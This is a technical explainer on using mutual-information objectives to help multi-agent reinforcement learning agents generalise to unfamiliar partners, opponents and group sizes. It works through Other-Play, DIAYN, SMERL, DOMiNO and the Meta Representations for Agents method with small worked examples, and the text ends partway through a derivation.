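# Mutual-information objectives for generalising to unseen partners and opponents

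## Why do agents fail with strangers, and what does mutual information measure?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents that train together adapt to one another, and part of what they learn works only within that group. Their performance can collapse when they face an unfamiliar teammate, a new opponent or a larger group. One family of remedies adds mutual information, a quantity from information theory, to the training objective. The usual version rewards an agent for having many distinguishable ways of acting, on the theory that one of them will suit a situation that never came up in training.

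### Games, policies and equilibrium

The standard model is the Markov game, a multi-step game for any number of agents. At each step, every agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i$ of the current state and picks an action $a^i$. The state and the joint action determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy, $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$, gives the probability of each action after each observation, and the agents' policies together form a joint policy $\pi$. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t$, where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

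Write $u_i(\pi)$ for agent $i$'s expected return. It depends on the whole joint policy, so a policy is good or bad only in the company of particular counterparts (a word that covers partners and opponents alike). A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, scored poker agents by their distance from equilibrium with a measure called NashConv, which adds up what each agent could gain by such a solo change:

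$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi'^i} u_i(\pi'^i,\pi^{-i})-u_i(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

### A game with two good answers

Suppose two players each choose A or B at the same time, without talking. Both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third, worse equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin. Each then expects 0.5 whatever it does, so neither can gain by changing.

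Suppose a pair of agents is trained twice from different random starting points, and one run settles on AA and the other on BB. Each pair is in equilibrium and scores a perfect 1. A new pair with one player from each run scores 0, the worst possible score. Either player could gain 1 by switching alone, so NashConv is 2, the largest value this game allows.

"Always A" is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it. Self-play means play with the partners an agent trained with, and cross-play means play with partners from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. Researchers train $S$ pairs, have the first player of every pair play with the second player of every pair, and put the scores in an $S \times S$ table. The average of the diagonal is the self-play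 score, the average of everything else is the cross-play score, and a large gap between them suggests arbitrary conventions. If half the runs of the A/B game settle on A and half on B, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is about 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching example in which robots learn to swerve left or right around each other, and robots from separate runs crash half the time.

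This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Treutlein and colleagues note that optimal policies in these games are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents, so a chess or Go program can develop any habits in self-play as long as it reaches an equilibrium. In cooperative games, an agent's habits can matter even if it reaches an equilibrium.

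### Other-Play and the cross-play test

Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without further training. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which learning algorithm separate teams should choose for their agents if they can agree on the algorithm but not on anything it will learn. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the last. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained players match about one time in nine. The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

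Their algorithm, Other-Play, finds that lever by training each agent with a randomly relabelled version of its partner. The designer lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings $\phi$ that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged, and the agents maximise $\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))]$, where $J$ is the shared expected return. A convention that depends on an arbitrary label fails under most relabellings, so training stops rewarding it.

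The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network architecture. Their base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then among the best for self-play. They used colour permutations as the symmetries, since swapping the card colours doesn't change the game.

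| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the self-play column are nearly equal, so they don't reveal the failure with strangers. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second". The auxiliary task, predicting whether a card is playable, helped slightly more than Other-Play did, which suggests that symmetry was only part of the problem. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot.

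Other-Play can fail too, and the A/B game is a simple example. Swapping the letters is a symmetry, so the scrambled partner plays A half the time whatever it has learned. Every joint policy therefore scores exactly 0.5, and the objective gives no reason to prefer AA or BB. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play can fail in this way, by leaving several incompatible policies tied for best. They fixed this with a tie-breaking rule that all parties share, then argued that zero-shot coordination was meant to work without an arbitrary shared rule. In a single round of the A/B game, strangers without labels cannot score above 0.5. Over many rounds they can do better by choosing at random until they match and then repeating that choice, which loses one round on average.

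Cross-play between seeds is also a fairly easy test. Wolski and colleagues built 22 variants of Other-Play for the card game Yokai, kept the 11 that played competently, and found that agents from different variants scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 within a variant. Changing the implementation therefore barely lowered the score, at least for that one algorithm and game. Scores can fall much further when a partner follows different conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report a Hanabi method with a strong bonus for random action that scores 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 between seeds, but only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players.

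In the same work, ordinary self-play on one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2 scores 145 with its own training partner and −81 with partners from other seeds. Other-Play scores 121 and −3. Coding agents, which are large language models that write a policy as a program and revise it after trial games, have closed most of that gap. Programs by GPT-6 Astra score 161 with their own partners and 155 across seeds. Coding agents still trail the best trained networks in Hanabi, in both self-play and cross-play, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge shared from pretraining may help them agree.

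### Three kinds of novelty

"Generalising to strangers" can mean coping with a new game (including one with a different number of agents), a new partner, or a new opponent. An agent can handle one of these and fail at another.

Good play depends on group size. In a Pac-Man game full of ghosts, a Pac-Man should mainly watch the ghosts. With many Pac-Men and few ghosts, competition for food matters more, and a policy learned in the ghost-heavy game doesn't account for it. *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) addresses games like these, where the roles stay the same but the number of agents in each role varies.

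In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested new games and new partners separately, in a task close to the A/B game. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only when both reach and stay on the same one of two goals. All methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Ordinary self-play failed when the goals moved, and so did training with a varied population of partners in a fixed layout. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts handled moved goals but did worse with a new partner. When both the goals and the partner changed, these agents earned about half as much as an agent trained on varied layouts and varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) had suggested that varying environments might be much more worthwhile than varying partners.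 The foraging result limits that claim, since agents with highly varied surroundings still formed conventions.

Besides conventions, free-riding can also cause trouble with new partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes how an agent learns to leave the demanding work to its partner and then meets a partner who won't do it.

With opponents, the policy that is safest against everyone may not be the one that scores highest against a particular opponent. In a version of the A/B game where one player scores on a match and the other on a mismatch, the equilibrium policy is to toss a fair coin, which scores 0.5 on average against anyone. But against an opponent who always plays A, the matching player could score 1 by always playing A too. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar difference in a small poker game, where one algorithm got closer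 to equilibrium, as measured by NashConv, but theirs won more against a fixed set of weaker bots.

They also found that separately trained agents can lose much of their reward when paired. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam, the pair's total reward fell by 34% on the easiest map and 72% on the hardest. In an apple-gathering game that needed little coordination, it fell by 0.3%. The loss seems to be larger when each agent's best action depends more on the other's.

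### Measuring dependence in bits

Information theory has a measure for that kind of dependence. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable $X$:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) Conditional entropy, $H(X\mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Mutual information is the difference, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

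$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

It is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Suppose an agent in the A/B game has two equally likely internal settings, $z=1$ and $z=2$, and always plays A under setting 1 and B under setting 2. An observer who can't see $z$ finds A and B equally likely, so $H(a)=1$ bit. An observer who can see $z$ can predict the action with certainty, so $H(a\mid z)=0$. The mutual information is therefore $1-0=1$ bit.

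Let each setting now give its own action only 90% of the time. The two actions are still equally common overall, so $H(a)$ stays at 1. What remains after seeing $z$ is the entropy of a 90/10 coin:

$$H(a\mid z)=0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}\approx 0.137+0.332=0.469$$

That leaves $I(z;a)\approx 0.53$ bits, so a 10% error rate removes nearly half the information. MacKay uses the same set-up in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* for a disk drive that flips one bit in ten. At 75% reliability about 0.19 bits remain, and at 50% none remain.

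The same number comes out of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from the overall action distribution $p(a)$ to the distribution under each setting, $p(a\mid z)$. In the example, this average is again $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)\approx 0.53$.

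Agents act on observations, so most training objectives use conditional mutual information, which is the information two variables share once a third is known:

$$I(X;Y\mid O)=H(X\mid O)-H(X\mid Y,O)$$

Conditioning on a third variable can lower or raise mutual information. Suppose a lamp shows A or B at random, and an agent's internal variable and its action both copy the lamp. The variable and the action share 1 bit, but they share nothing given the lamp, because the lamp already fixes both. If $z$ is instead a fair coin that decides whether the agent copies the lamp or does the opposite, then $z$ and the action are independent overall, but they share 1 bit once the lamp is known.

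### Codes, representations and policy sets

The internal setting $z$ is a latent code, a variable that the agent samples to select one of its ways of acting, so the policy becomes $\pi(a\mid o,z)$. The policy can condition in the same way on a meta-representation, a learned variable that represents the game or the counterpart. For Zhang, Han and colleagues, the meta-representation is a set of weights $g$, computed from the observation and the code, that determine how heavily each other agent counts in a decision. An agent's policy set is all the policies it can produce by varying its code or meta-representation.

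With two noiseless codes, the policy set in the A/B game contains "always A" and "always B", so it includes the right reply to a partner from either training run, whereas no single policy suits both. An agent that draws its code at random still matches its partner only half the time, so the set helps only if the agent can choose a code using evidence about the partner, such as a few trial rounds.

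Designers can put an information term in three places. One is between the code and the actions, where the term is $I(z;a\mid o)$, or $I(g;a\mid o)$ if a meta-representation selects the behaviour. This term is high when different codes lead to different actions in the same situation, as in the calculation above.

The term $I(m;g\mid o)$ measures the mutual information between the game and the representation $g$, where $m$ is basic facts about the game, such as the number of agents in each role. It is high when the representation changes from game to game. Maximising it does not directly encourage the policy to use the representation, since the policy could ignore the group size even if the representation recorded it perfectly. Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore maximise this term together with $I(g;a\mid o)$.

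The remaining mutual-information term, $I(c;a\mid o)$, measures the dependence between an agent's actions $a$ and what it has seen of its counterpart $c$, such as the last move, given everything else it observes $o$. In a repeated A/B game with a partner who chooses either letter at random with equal probability, this term is 1 bit for a player who copies the partner's previous move and 0 for a player who always chooses A. Hu and colleagues tabulated a related quantity in Hanabi, the probability of each action given the partner's last one, and found very different tables for two SAD agents that failed when paired. Researchers disagree about whether to increase or reduce this term. Some objectives reduce it so that an agent relies less on the habits of its training partners.

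## What behaviour does the objective reward?

When a learned representation $g$ selects the behaviour, the information term is

$$I(g;a\mid o)=H(a\mid o)-H(a\mid o,g)$$

Training can raise this difference by making actions more varied across representations, which raises $H(a\mid o)$, or by making them more predictable within each one, which lowers $H(a\mid o,g)$. The A/B game shows why neither is enough alone. Suppose $g$ has two equally likely values and the agent has nothing to observe:

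| Behaviour | $H(a\mid o)$ | $H(a\mid o,g)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, whatever $g$ is | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A fair coin, whatever $g$ is | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| A under one value, B under the other | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The agent that always plays A is predictable but has no variety. The coin-tossing agent has variety, but its actions don't depend on $g$. An ordinary bonus for random actions, which rewards high $H(a\mid o,g)$, would favour the coin-tossing agent.

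The term also can't exceed the entropy of $g$ or the entropy of the actions, so in a game with two actions it is at most 1 bit, however many values $g$ can take.

### Skills without a reward

The table has no column for return because the calculation uses only how often $g$ takes each value and what the agent then does. If players scored for a mismatch instead of a match, every number in the table would stay the same. An agent that maximises only this term can therefore settle on any set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart, including useless ones.

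Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, deliberately left out the task reward. Their method, DIAYN, trains simulated robots to acquire skills before they are given a task. At the start of each episode the robot draws a random code and keeps it to the end. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the code from the states the robot visits, and the robot gets a higher reward when the prediction is confident and correct. The half-cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Some skills happened to solve standard benchmark tasks, but the objective rewarded falling over as much as running if the discriminator could recognise it.

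DIAYN's full objective differs from the term above in a telling way. With $s$ for the state and $z$ for the code, it is

$$I(s;z)+H(a\mid s)-I(z;a\mid s)=H(z)-H(z\mid s)+H(a\mid s,z)$$

Eysenbach and colleagues' objective subtracts a term like the one Zhang, Han and colleagues add. Eysenbach and colleagues reasoned that some actions have no visible effect, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it, so they wanted skills to differ in the states they reach. They also wanted each skill to act as randomly as it could while remaining recognisable, because a skill that acts randomly has to keep well away from the states other skills reach if it is to be recognised. Maximising $I(g;a\mid o)$ instead rewards actions that are predictable once $g$ is known.

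Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that skills that maximise information about states don't include the best policy for every possible reward, however many skills there are. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built a five-state world in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. An agent using any set of skills that is optimal for DIAYN learns that fact at most half the time. This suggests that DIAYN may prepare agents poorly for unseen partners, since an agent that has to work out its partner's convention needs to seek similar evidence.

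### Putting the return back

One repair adds the information term to the expected return $J$, with a fixed weight $\lambda$ that sets how much return a bit is worth:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)+\lambda\,I(g;a\mid o)$$

The other keeps information as the goal but requires every policy in the set to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable return, $J^*$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; I(g;a\mid o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_g)\ge J^*-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } g$$

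*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses a weighted sum to help teams explore. All the agents in a team receive the same code at the start of an episode, so they try out a joint plan instead of experimenting separately. The information term links the code to the team's whole trajectory (its sequence of states and actions). In one StarCraft II test, two soldiers could reach an enemy by a short corridor or a long one, and the researchers closed the short one halfway through training. MAVEN's team soon switched to the long corridor, while QMIX, the method MAVEN extends, failed to recover. However, training continued after the closure, so the test measured how fast a team relearns, and relearning is easier than being ready for a change in advance.

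A fixed weight $\lambda$ on the information can rule out any compromise between return and information. Suppose the partner in the A/B game always plays A. The agent plays A under code 1, and plays B with probability $q$ under code 2. If the codes are equally likely, the expected return is $1-q/2$. The information rises from 0 bits at $q=0$ to 1 bit at $q=1$, but is only 0.31 bits at $q=0.5$. Because the return falls in a straight line while the information curves upwards, the weighted sum is always highest at one end or the other. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the best choice is $q=0$ and the two codes are identical. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the best choice is $q=1$ and code 2 fails every time. A constraint with $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows a compromise by capping $q$ at 0.1, though the information is then only about 0.05 bits.

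Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, saw a similar jump when they trained sets of ten policies to make a simulated walker stand. As they changed the fixed weight, the set went abruptly from all diversity and no quality to the opposite. Their own method, DOMiNO, enforces a constraint by adjusting the weight for each policy during training. The weight on return goes up when the policy falls below the required return and down when it exceeds it. This gave a smooth trade-off. (They measured diversity by distance between behaviours instead of mutual information, and used the same measure for every method in the comparison.)

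SMERL, introduced in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), falls between the two repairs. It states the constraint but implements it as a switch. The agent always earns the task reward, but it earns DIAYN's bonus only in episodes where its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In Zahavy and colleagues' comparison, the switch could find good sets of policies but needed careful tuning. The bonus weight that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity at other set sizes.

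### A flourish is worth as much as a convention

A return constraint removes behaviour that lowers reward, such as falling over in a race, but still allows differences that don't affect reward. An extension of the A/B game, made up here for illustration, shows how many such differences can remain.

Each player now picks a letter, A or B, and a flourish, 0 or 1, such as whether to tap the table. This gives four actions, A0, A1, B0 and B1, but only the letters affect the score. The two training partners share a code, as in MAVEN, and each code determines one action. After training, the agent meets a stranger who always plays B.

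| Actions in the policy set | Information | Self-play return | Best return with the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, A1 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| A0, B0 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| A0, A1, B0, B1 | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |

The two-code sets have the same information and a perfect self-play return, so they rank equally for every weight $\lambda$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon$. Training could therefore end with either set, although only one contains a policy that suits the stranger.

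With four codes, the information can reach its maximum of 2 bits only if each code has its own action, so the set must then cover both conventions. Three codes at their maximum would also cover both, since only two of the actions contain an A. More codes are needed as harmless variation grows. With ten flourishes, ten codes could reach their maximum of $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits without ever using B.

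Real tasks allow many more superficial differences in behaviour than this. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable but not meaningfully diverse. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) add in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* that more complex bodies have more ways to differ meaninglessly. They train robots in games such as sumo and boxing against earlier versions of themselves, using a weighted sum of the game reward and an information term. They think the game determines which behaviours emerge, and the information term mainly attaches those behaviours to separate codes. They also hide the opponent from the discriminator so that a skill can't earn the information bonus from something the opponent did.

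### From diversity to generalisation

The case for the objective rests on three premises: the policy set contains a policy that suits the unseen partner or opponent, the agent can find that policy, and the differences between the agent's actions matter to that partner or opponent.

Kumar and colleagues argue most explicitly for the premise that the set contains a suitable policy. Their example is a walker who remembers several good paths through a forest, and so can take another when a tree falls across the shortest one. They define the new environments that SMERL should handle as those whose best policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best return when run in the training environment, and follows the same trajectories in both environments. They conclude that, with enough codes to cover every near-optimal policy, the constrained objective puts the right policy in the set.

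Partners fit this definition less well than paths do. Rho and colleagues point out that a counterpart with a fixed policy is equivalent to part of the environment. Suppose the training partner always plays A and the new one always plays B. The best reply to the new partner is "always B", which scored 0 in training, so the return constraint excludes it. The same policy can qualify if both training partners share a code and move to B together. Whether the right policy counts as near-optimal therefore depends on how the training partners behave, a complication that doesn't arise with a blocked path.

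The agent can find the right policy only if it has time to try several. SMERL tries each code for one episode in the new environment and keeps the one with the highest return. A one-round A/B game leaves no time for that, so a larger set of policies doesn't help. Trial results would also be harder to interpret if the partner were trying out different policies too.

Kumar and colleagues tested the whole argument on three simulated robots. They trained each robot in a single environment with five codes, then introduced an obstacle, a force on one joint or a temporary motor failure, at increasing strengths. They gave each method with several codes one trial episode per code, then scored the chosen policy over five more episodes. In all nine combinations of robot and disturbance, SMERL was at least as robust as soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard learning algorithm it builds on. Adding DIAYN's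 bonus to the task reward with a fixed weight was less consistent, though it beat SMERL when the walking robot's motors failed. On most tests, every method failed once the disturbance was large enough.

Having several attempts accounted for some of the gain. SAC with five codes and no diversity bonus beat SAC with one policy in eight of the nine combinations. SMERL did better still, which is the evidence that diversity itself helped. Choosing by trial was also necessary, because results in training were a poor guide. These are the returns of three of the half-cheetah's five policies in one run (closer to zero is better):

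| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 3 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86 | −133 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −398 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −284 | −670 |

Of the five policies, policy 5 performed best in training but second worst at a force of 300, and policy 3 performed worst in training but best at a force of 500.

The evidence has weak points. Each method had three training runs, and the researchers chose SMERL's settings by checking performance with one of the obstacles, so that kind of disturbance wasn't wholly new. More importantly, the robots acted alone, so the experiments didn't test generalisation to unseen partners or opponents.

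Zahavy and colleagues ran a similar test with ten policies and ten trial episodes for each. Under large disturbances, DOMiNO's chosen policy earned roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only for reward. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) later compared SMERL and DOMiNO with its own method, QDAC, and several evolutionary algorithms. No method was best at everything. QDAC kept a simulated humanoid walking with no control of its left knee, but it couldn't adapt to changes in gravity, where DOMiNO did better.

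Much of this later work changes how it measures diversity, which affects whether the differences it rewards matter. Mutual information stops rising once an observer can identify every code, even if the behaviours barely differ, whereas a distance keeps rising as the behaviours move apart. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that replace mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become another. Mutual information is still used elsewhere, and *UpSkill* (2026) applies it to language models to get more varied answers to the same question.

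DOMiNO and QDAC compare policies by features of their behaviour, such as joint positions or how often each foot touches the ground. In the flourish game, a feature that recorded only the letter would put A0 and A1 at distance zero, and a set that maximised distance would have to include B. But the designer would have to know beforehand that letters matter and flourishes don't. Grillotti and colleagues acknowledge that choosing features takes expert knowledge of the task. The designer may not know which differences an unfamiliar partner will respond to.

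## How does Meta Representations for Agents train with this objective?

In Meta Representations for Agents (MRA), policies differ in which other agents they attend to. Zhang and colleagues designed the method, in *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for games that keep the same roles but vary the number of agents in each role. They reasoned that good play differs between these games mainly in where attention is focused, so they built a set of policies with different focuses.

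Meta Representations for Agents was first posted in August 2021, revised in January 2022, and presented at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents in 2023. The abstract of the 2023 version describes the same method and makes the same two main claims: equilibrium in unseen games if the code space is large enough, and fast adaptation if it isn't. It omits the 2022 abstract's assumption for the first claim, which limits how much one agent's change of policy can alter the game. The settings and results below come from the January 2022 text.

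### Choosing whom to watch

An agent in a 24-agent game has much more to observe than an agent in a 3-agent game, but a neural network usually needs an input of fixed length. MRA gets around this with self-attention, the mechanism that language models use to weigh the words in a text. Agent $i$'s observation consists of its own properties, such as its speed, and an entry $o^i_j$ for each other agent $j$, such as the distance to it. The network gives each other agent a relevance score $s_{ij}$, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average $e^i$ of the entries:

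$$g^{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(s_{il})},\qquad e^i=\sum_{j\neq i}g^{ij}\,V(o^i_j)$$

Here $V$ is a learned linear transformation. The average has the same length whether it covers two other agents or forty-seven. The weights $g^{ij}$ form the relational graph $g$, and the policy is conditioned on this graph.

Suppose a Pac-Man sees one ghost and one rival Pac-Man. If the ghost's score is 2 and the rival's is 0, the ghost gets a weight of 0.88 and the rival 0.12, so the average mostly describes the ghost. If the scores are swapped, the Pac-Man has nearly the same information but acts mainly on what its rival is doing.

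In the default design, the network has six attention heads that each score differently, and the latent code $z$ is a number from one to six that selects a head. In symbols, $g=\phi(o,z)$, where $\phi$ denotes the attention parameters. Each agent draws its code at the start of an episode from a learned distribution $p(z\mid m;\psi)$, where $m$ is the number of agents in each role. It keeps that code for the whole episode, but the graph changes at every step as the other agents move.

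The remaining parameters, $\theta$, cover $V$ and the layers that turn the average into an action. Agents in the same role share all their parameters. Zhang and colleagues think of the graph as holding what is specific to one game and $\theta$ as holding what all the games have in common, namely how to act well given a focus of attention. They also tried appending the code to each entry of the observation and multiplying it with each entry. Both worked, but using the code to select a head worked best.

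### Practising with the wrong focus

A Pac-Man that trained in a ghost-heavy game while attending only to the ghosts would learn little about competing for food. MRA therefore also trains the Pac-Man in that game with other graphs, including ones that put extra weight on its rivals. Such a graph is suboptimal there, but the Pac-Man still has to collect what reward it can. Zhang and colleagues expect it to learn to avoid ghosts while moving towards food that few rivals are after. In a later game full of Pac-Men, it would already know how to act with its attention on rivals, which suits that game.

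The objective for $\theta$ is the expected return averaged over training games and over graphs, good and bad:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{m,g}\big[u_i^{m}(\pi^i_{\theta,g},\,\pi^{-i})\big]$$

Here $u_i^m$ is agent $i$'s expected return in game $m$. Ordinary multi-task training would find the single best graph for each game and maximise the return with that graph.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of two learned graphs in a game where agents earn more by occupying larger and less crowded resources. One agent moves left when it attends mostly to the agents occupying a resource at the top of the map, and up when it attends mostly to those on the left. Moving up may well be the worse choice because the top resource is smaller, but in both cases the agent follows a useful rule by heading for a resource with fewer agents on it.

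This helps in an unseen game only if a good decision under a given focus remains good when the population changes. A Pac-Man surrounded by ghosts might learn to avoid food whatever its rivals are doing, which would be harmful in a game with few ghosts. The approach seems more plausible when a change in the number of agents alters which considerations matter most than when it alters how an agent should respond to each of them.

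### Return for the policy, information for the attention

Nothing in the return objective keeps the six heads different from one another. Training therefore alternates it with the information objective, which applies to the attention and the code distribution:

$$\max_{\phi,\psi}\; I(g;a\mid o)+I(m;g\mid o)$$

To estimate the first term, the algorithm compares the probability of an action under the agent's own graph with its average probability under graphs $g_1,\dots,g_n$ from freshly drawn codes:

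$$I(g;a\mid o)\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid o,g)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(a\mid o,g_k)}\right]$$

The noisy A/B agent has two codes, each of which gives its own action 90% of the time. With enough fresh codes, the estimate for this agent settles at 0.53 bits, the same as the direct calculation. If both codes led to the same behaviour, every ratio would be 1 and the estimate would be 0. With six codes, the term can't exceed $\log_2 6\approx 2.58$ bits.

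The second term uses a classifier, a separate network that predicts which training game an agent is in from its observation and its graph. With four training games, the estimate is $\log_2 4=2$ bits plus the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to the right game. A classifier that is always certain and correct gives 2 bits, and one that assigns 25% to every game gives 0. The classifier and $\psi$ train together on this prediction, so $p(z\mid m)$ shifts towards codes whose graphs reveal the game. (A code is a discrete choice, which would normally block the gradient, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax.)

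The two terms can conflict over how games use the codes. If each game always used one code of its own, the classifier could identify the game from the code, but the first estimate would fall to zero because every freshly drawn code for that game would be the same. If six codes were divided among four games without overlap, at least two games would have only one code. The conflict is probably mild here because the observation has an entry for every other agent, which already reveals the group size. For the same reason, the classifier's score may include information that came from the observation rather than the graph.

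More importantly, return never trains the attention during this phase. The return objective changes only $\theta$, using graphs that $\phi$ has already produced, and $\phi$ changes only to make actions more distinguishable. A head that nearly ignores the ghosts could therefore persist as long as it led to distinctive behaviour, however many Pac-Men died as a result. Training $\theta$ could only improve the return obtained with the graphs that head produces.

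This makes MRA different from both repairs that add return to an information objective. It has no weight $\lambda$ to trade information against return, and it doesn't check each policy against a minimum return as DOMiNO does. Zhang and colleagues state a constrained problem, in which every policy has to be close to equilibrium in some training game, and present the alternation as an approximation to it. They argue that raising the average return will make the policies satisfy this constraint in the long run. But the average can rise while one policy's return stays low, so the approximation may leave bad policies in the set.

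Each MRA agent also draws its own code, whereas a MAVEN team shares one. If two MRA agents played the A/B game and equally likely codes chose their letters, they would match only half the time, while two agents that ignored their codes and always chose A would match every time. Training $\theta$ for return would therefore push them towards one letter, and their policy set would lose the other convention. MRA is better suited to games such as collecting treasure, where one agent can usefully change its focus without its teammates changing theirs.

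### One pass of training

The algorithm cycles through the training games. Suppose it has reached the game with twelve agents.

1. The game resets, and each agent draws a code from $p(z\mid m)$ to use for the whole episode, which lasts 20 steps.
2. At each step, the head that the code selects turns the agent's observation into a graph. The agent samples an action from $\pi(a\mid o,g;\theta)$, and the algorithm stores everyone's observations, actions, graphs and rewards in a memory for that game.
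3. The algorithm draws 1,024 stored steps and uses them to update a critic, a network that estimates each agent's return from what all the agents see and do. It then adjusts $\theta$ to make actions with high estimates more likely. It does this ten times, which takes $\theta$ to a new value, $\theta_{10}$.
4. It replaces $\theta$ with $\theta+\alpha(\theta_{10}-\theta)$.
5. It samples fresh codes, estimates how distinguishable the actions are, and adjusts $\phi$ to raise the estimate.
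6. It trains the classifier and $\psi$ to predict the game, updates the slow-moving copies of the networks that keep training stable, and goes on to the next game.

The critic can see everything because only training needs it. Once training is over, each agent acts on its own observation and code.

Storing the graphs saves data and also lets the policy train with many more than six focuses. The heads change throughout training, so the memory comes to hold graphs that the current heads would no longer produce, and updates to $\theta$ use these old graphs too.

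### Why take ten steps before moving on?

Six codes are far fewer than Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires for a ready-made equilibrium policy in every unseen game, so they instead look for parameters that can adapt to a new game with a little further training. They borrow a technique from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that takes several gradient steps on one task and then moves the initial parameters towards the resulting ones.

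Two steps are enough to show how this works. Let $L_1(\theta)$ and $L_2(\theta)$ be the estimated return on two batches of data, and let $\beta$ be the step size. The first step moves $\theta$ by $\beta\nabla L_1(\theta)$. The second follows the gradient of $L_2$ at the new position, which differs a little from the gradient at the old one. To a first approximation, the total movement is

$$\beta\,(\nabla L_1+\nabla L_2)+\beta^2\,\nabla^2L_2\,\nabla L_1$$

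where every derivative is at the starting point. Either batch may come first. Averaging over the two orders turns the last part into

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla\big(\nabla L_1\cdot\nabla L_2\big)$$

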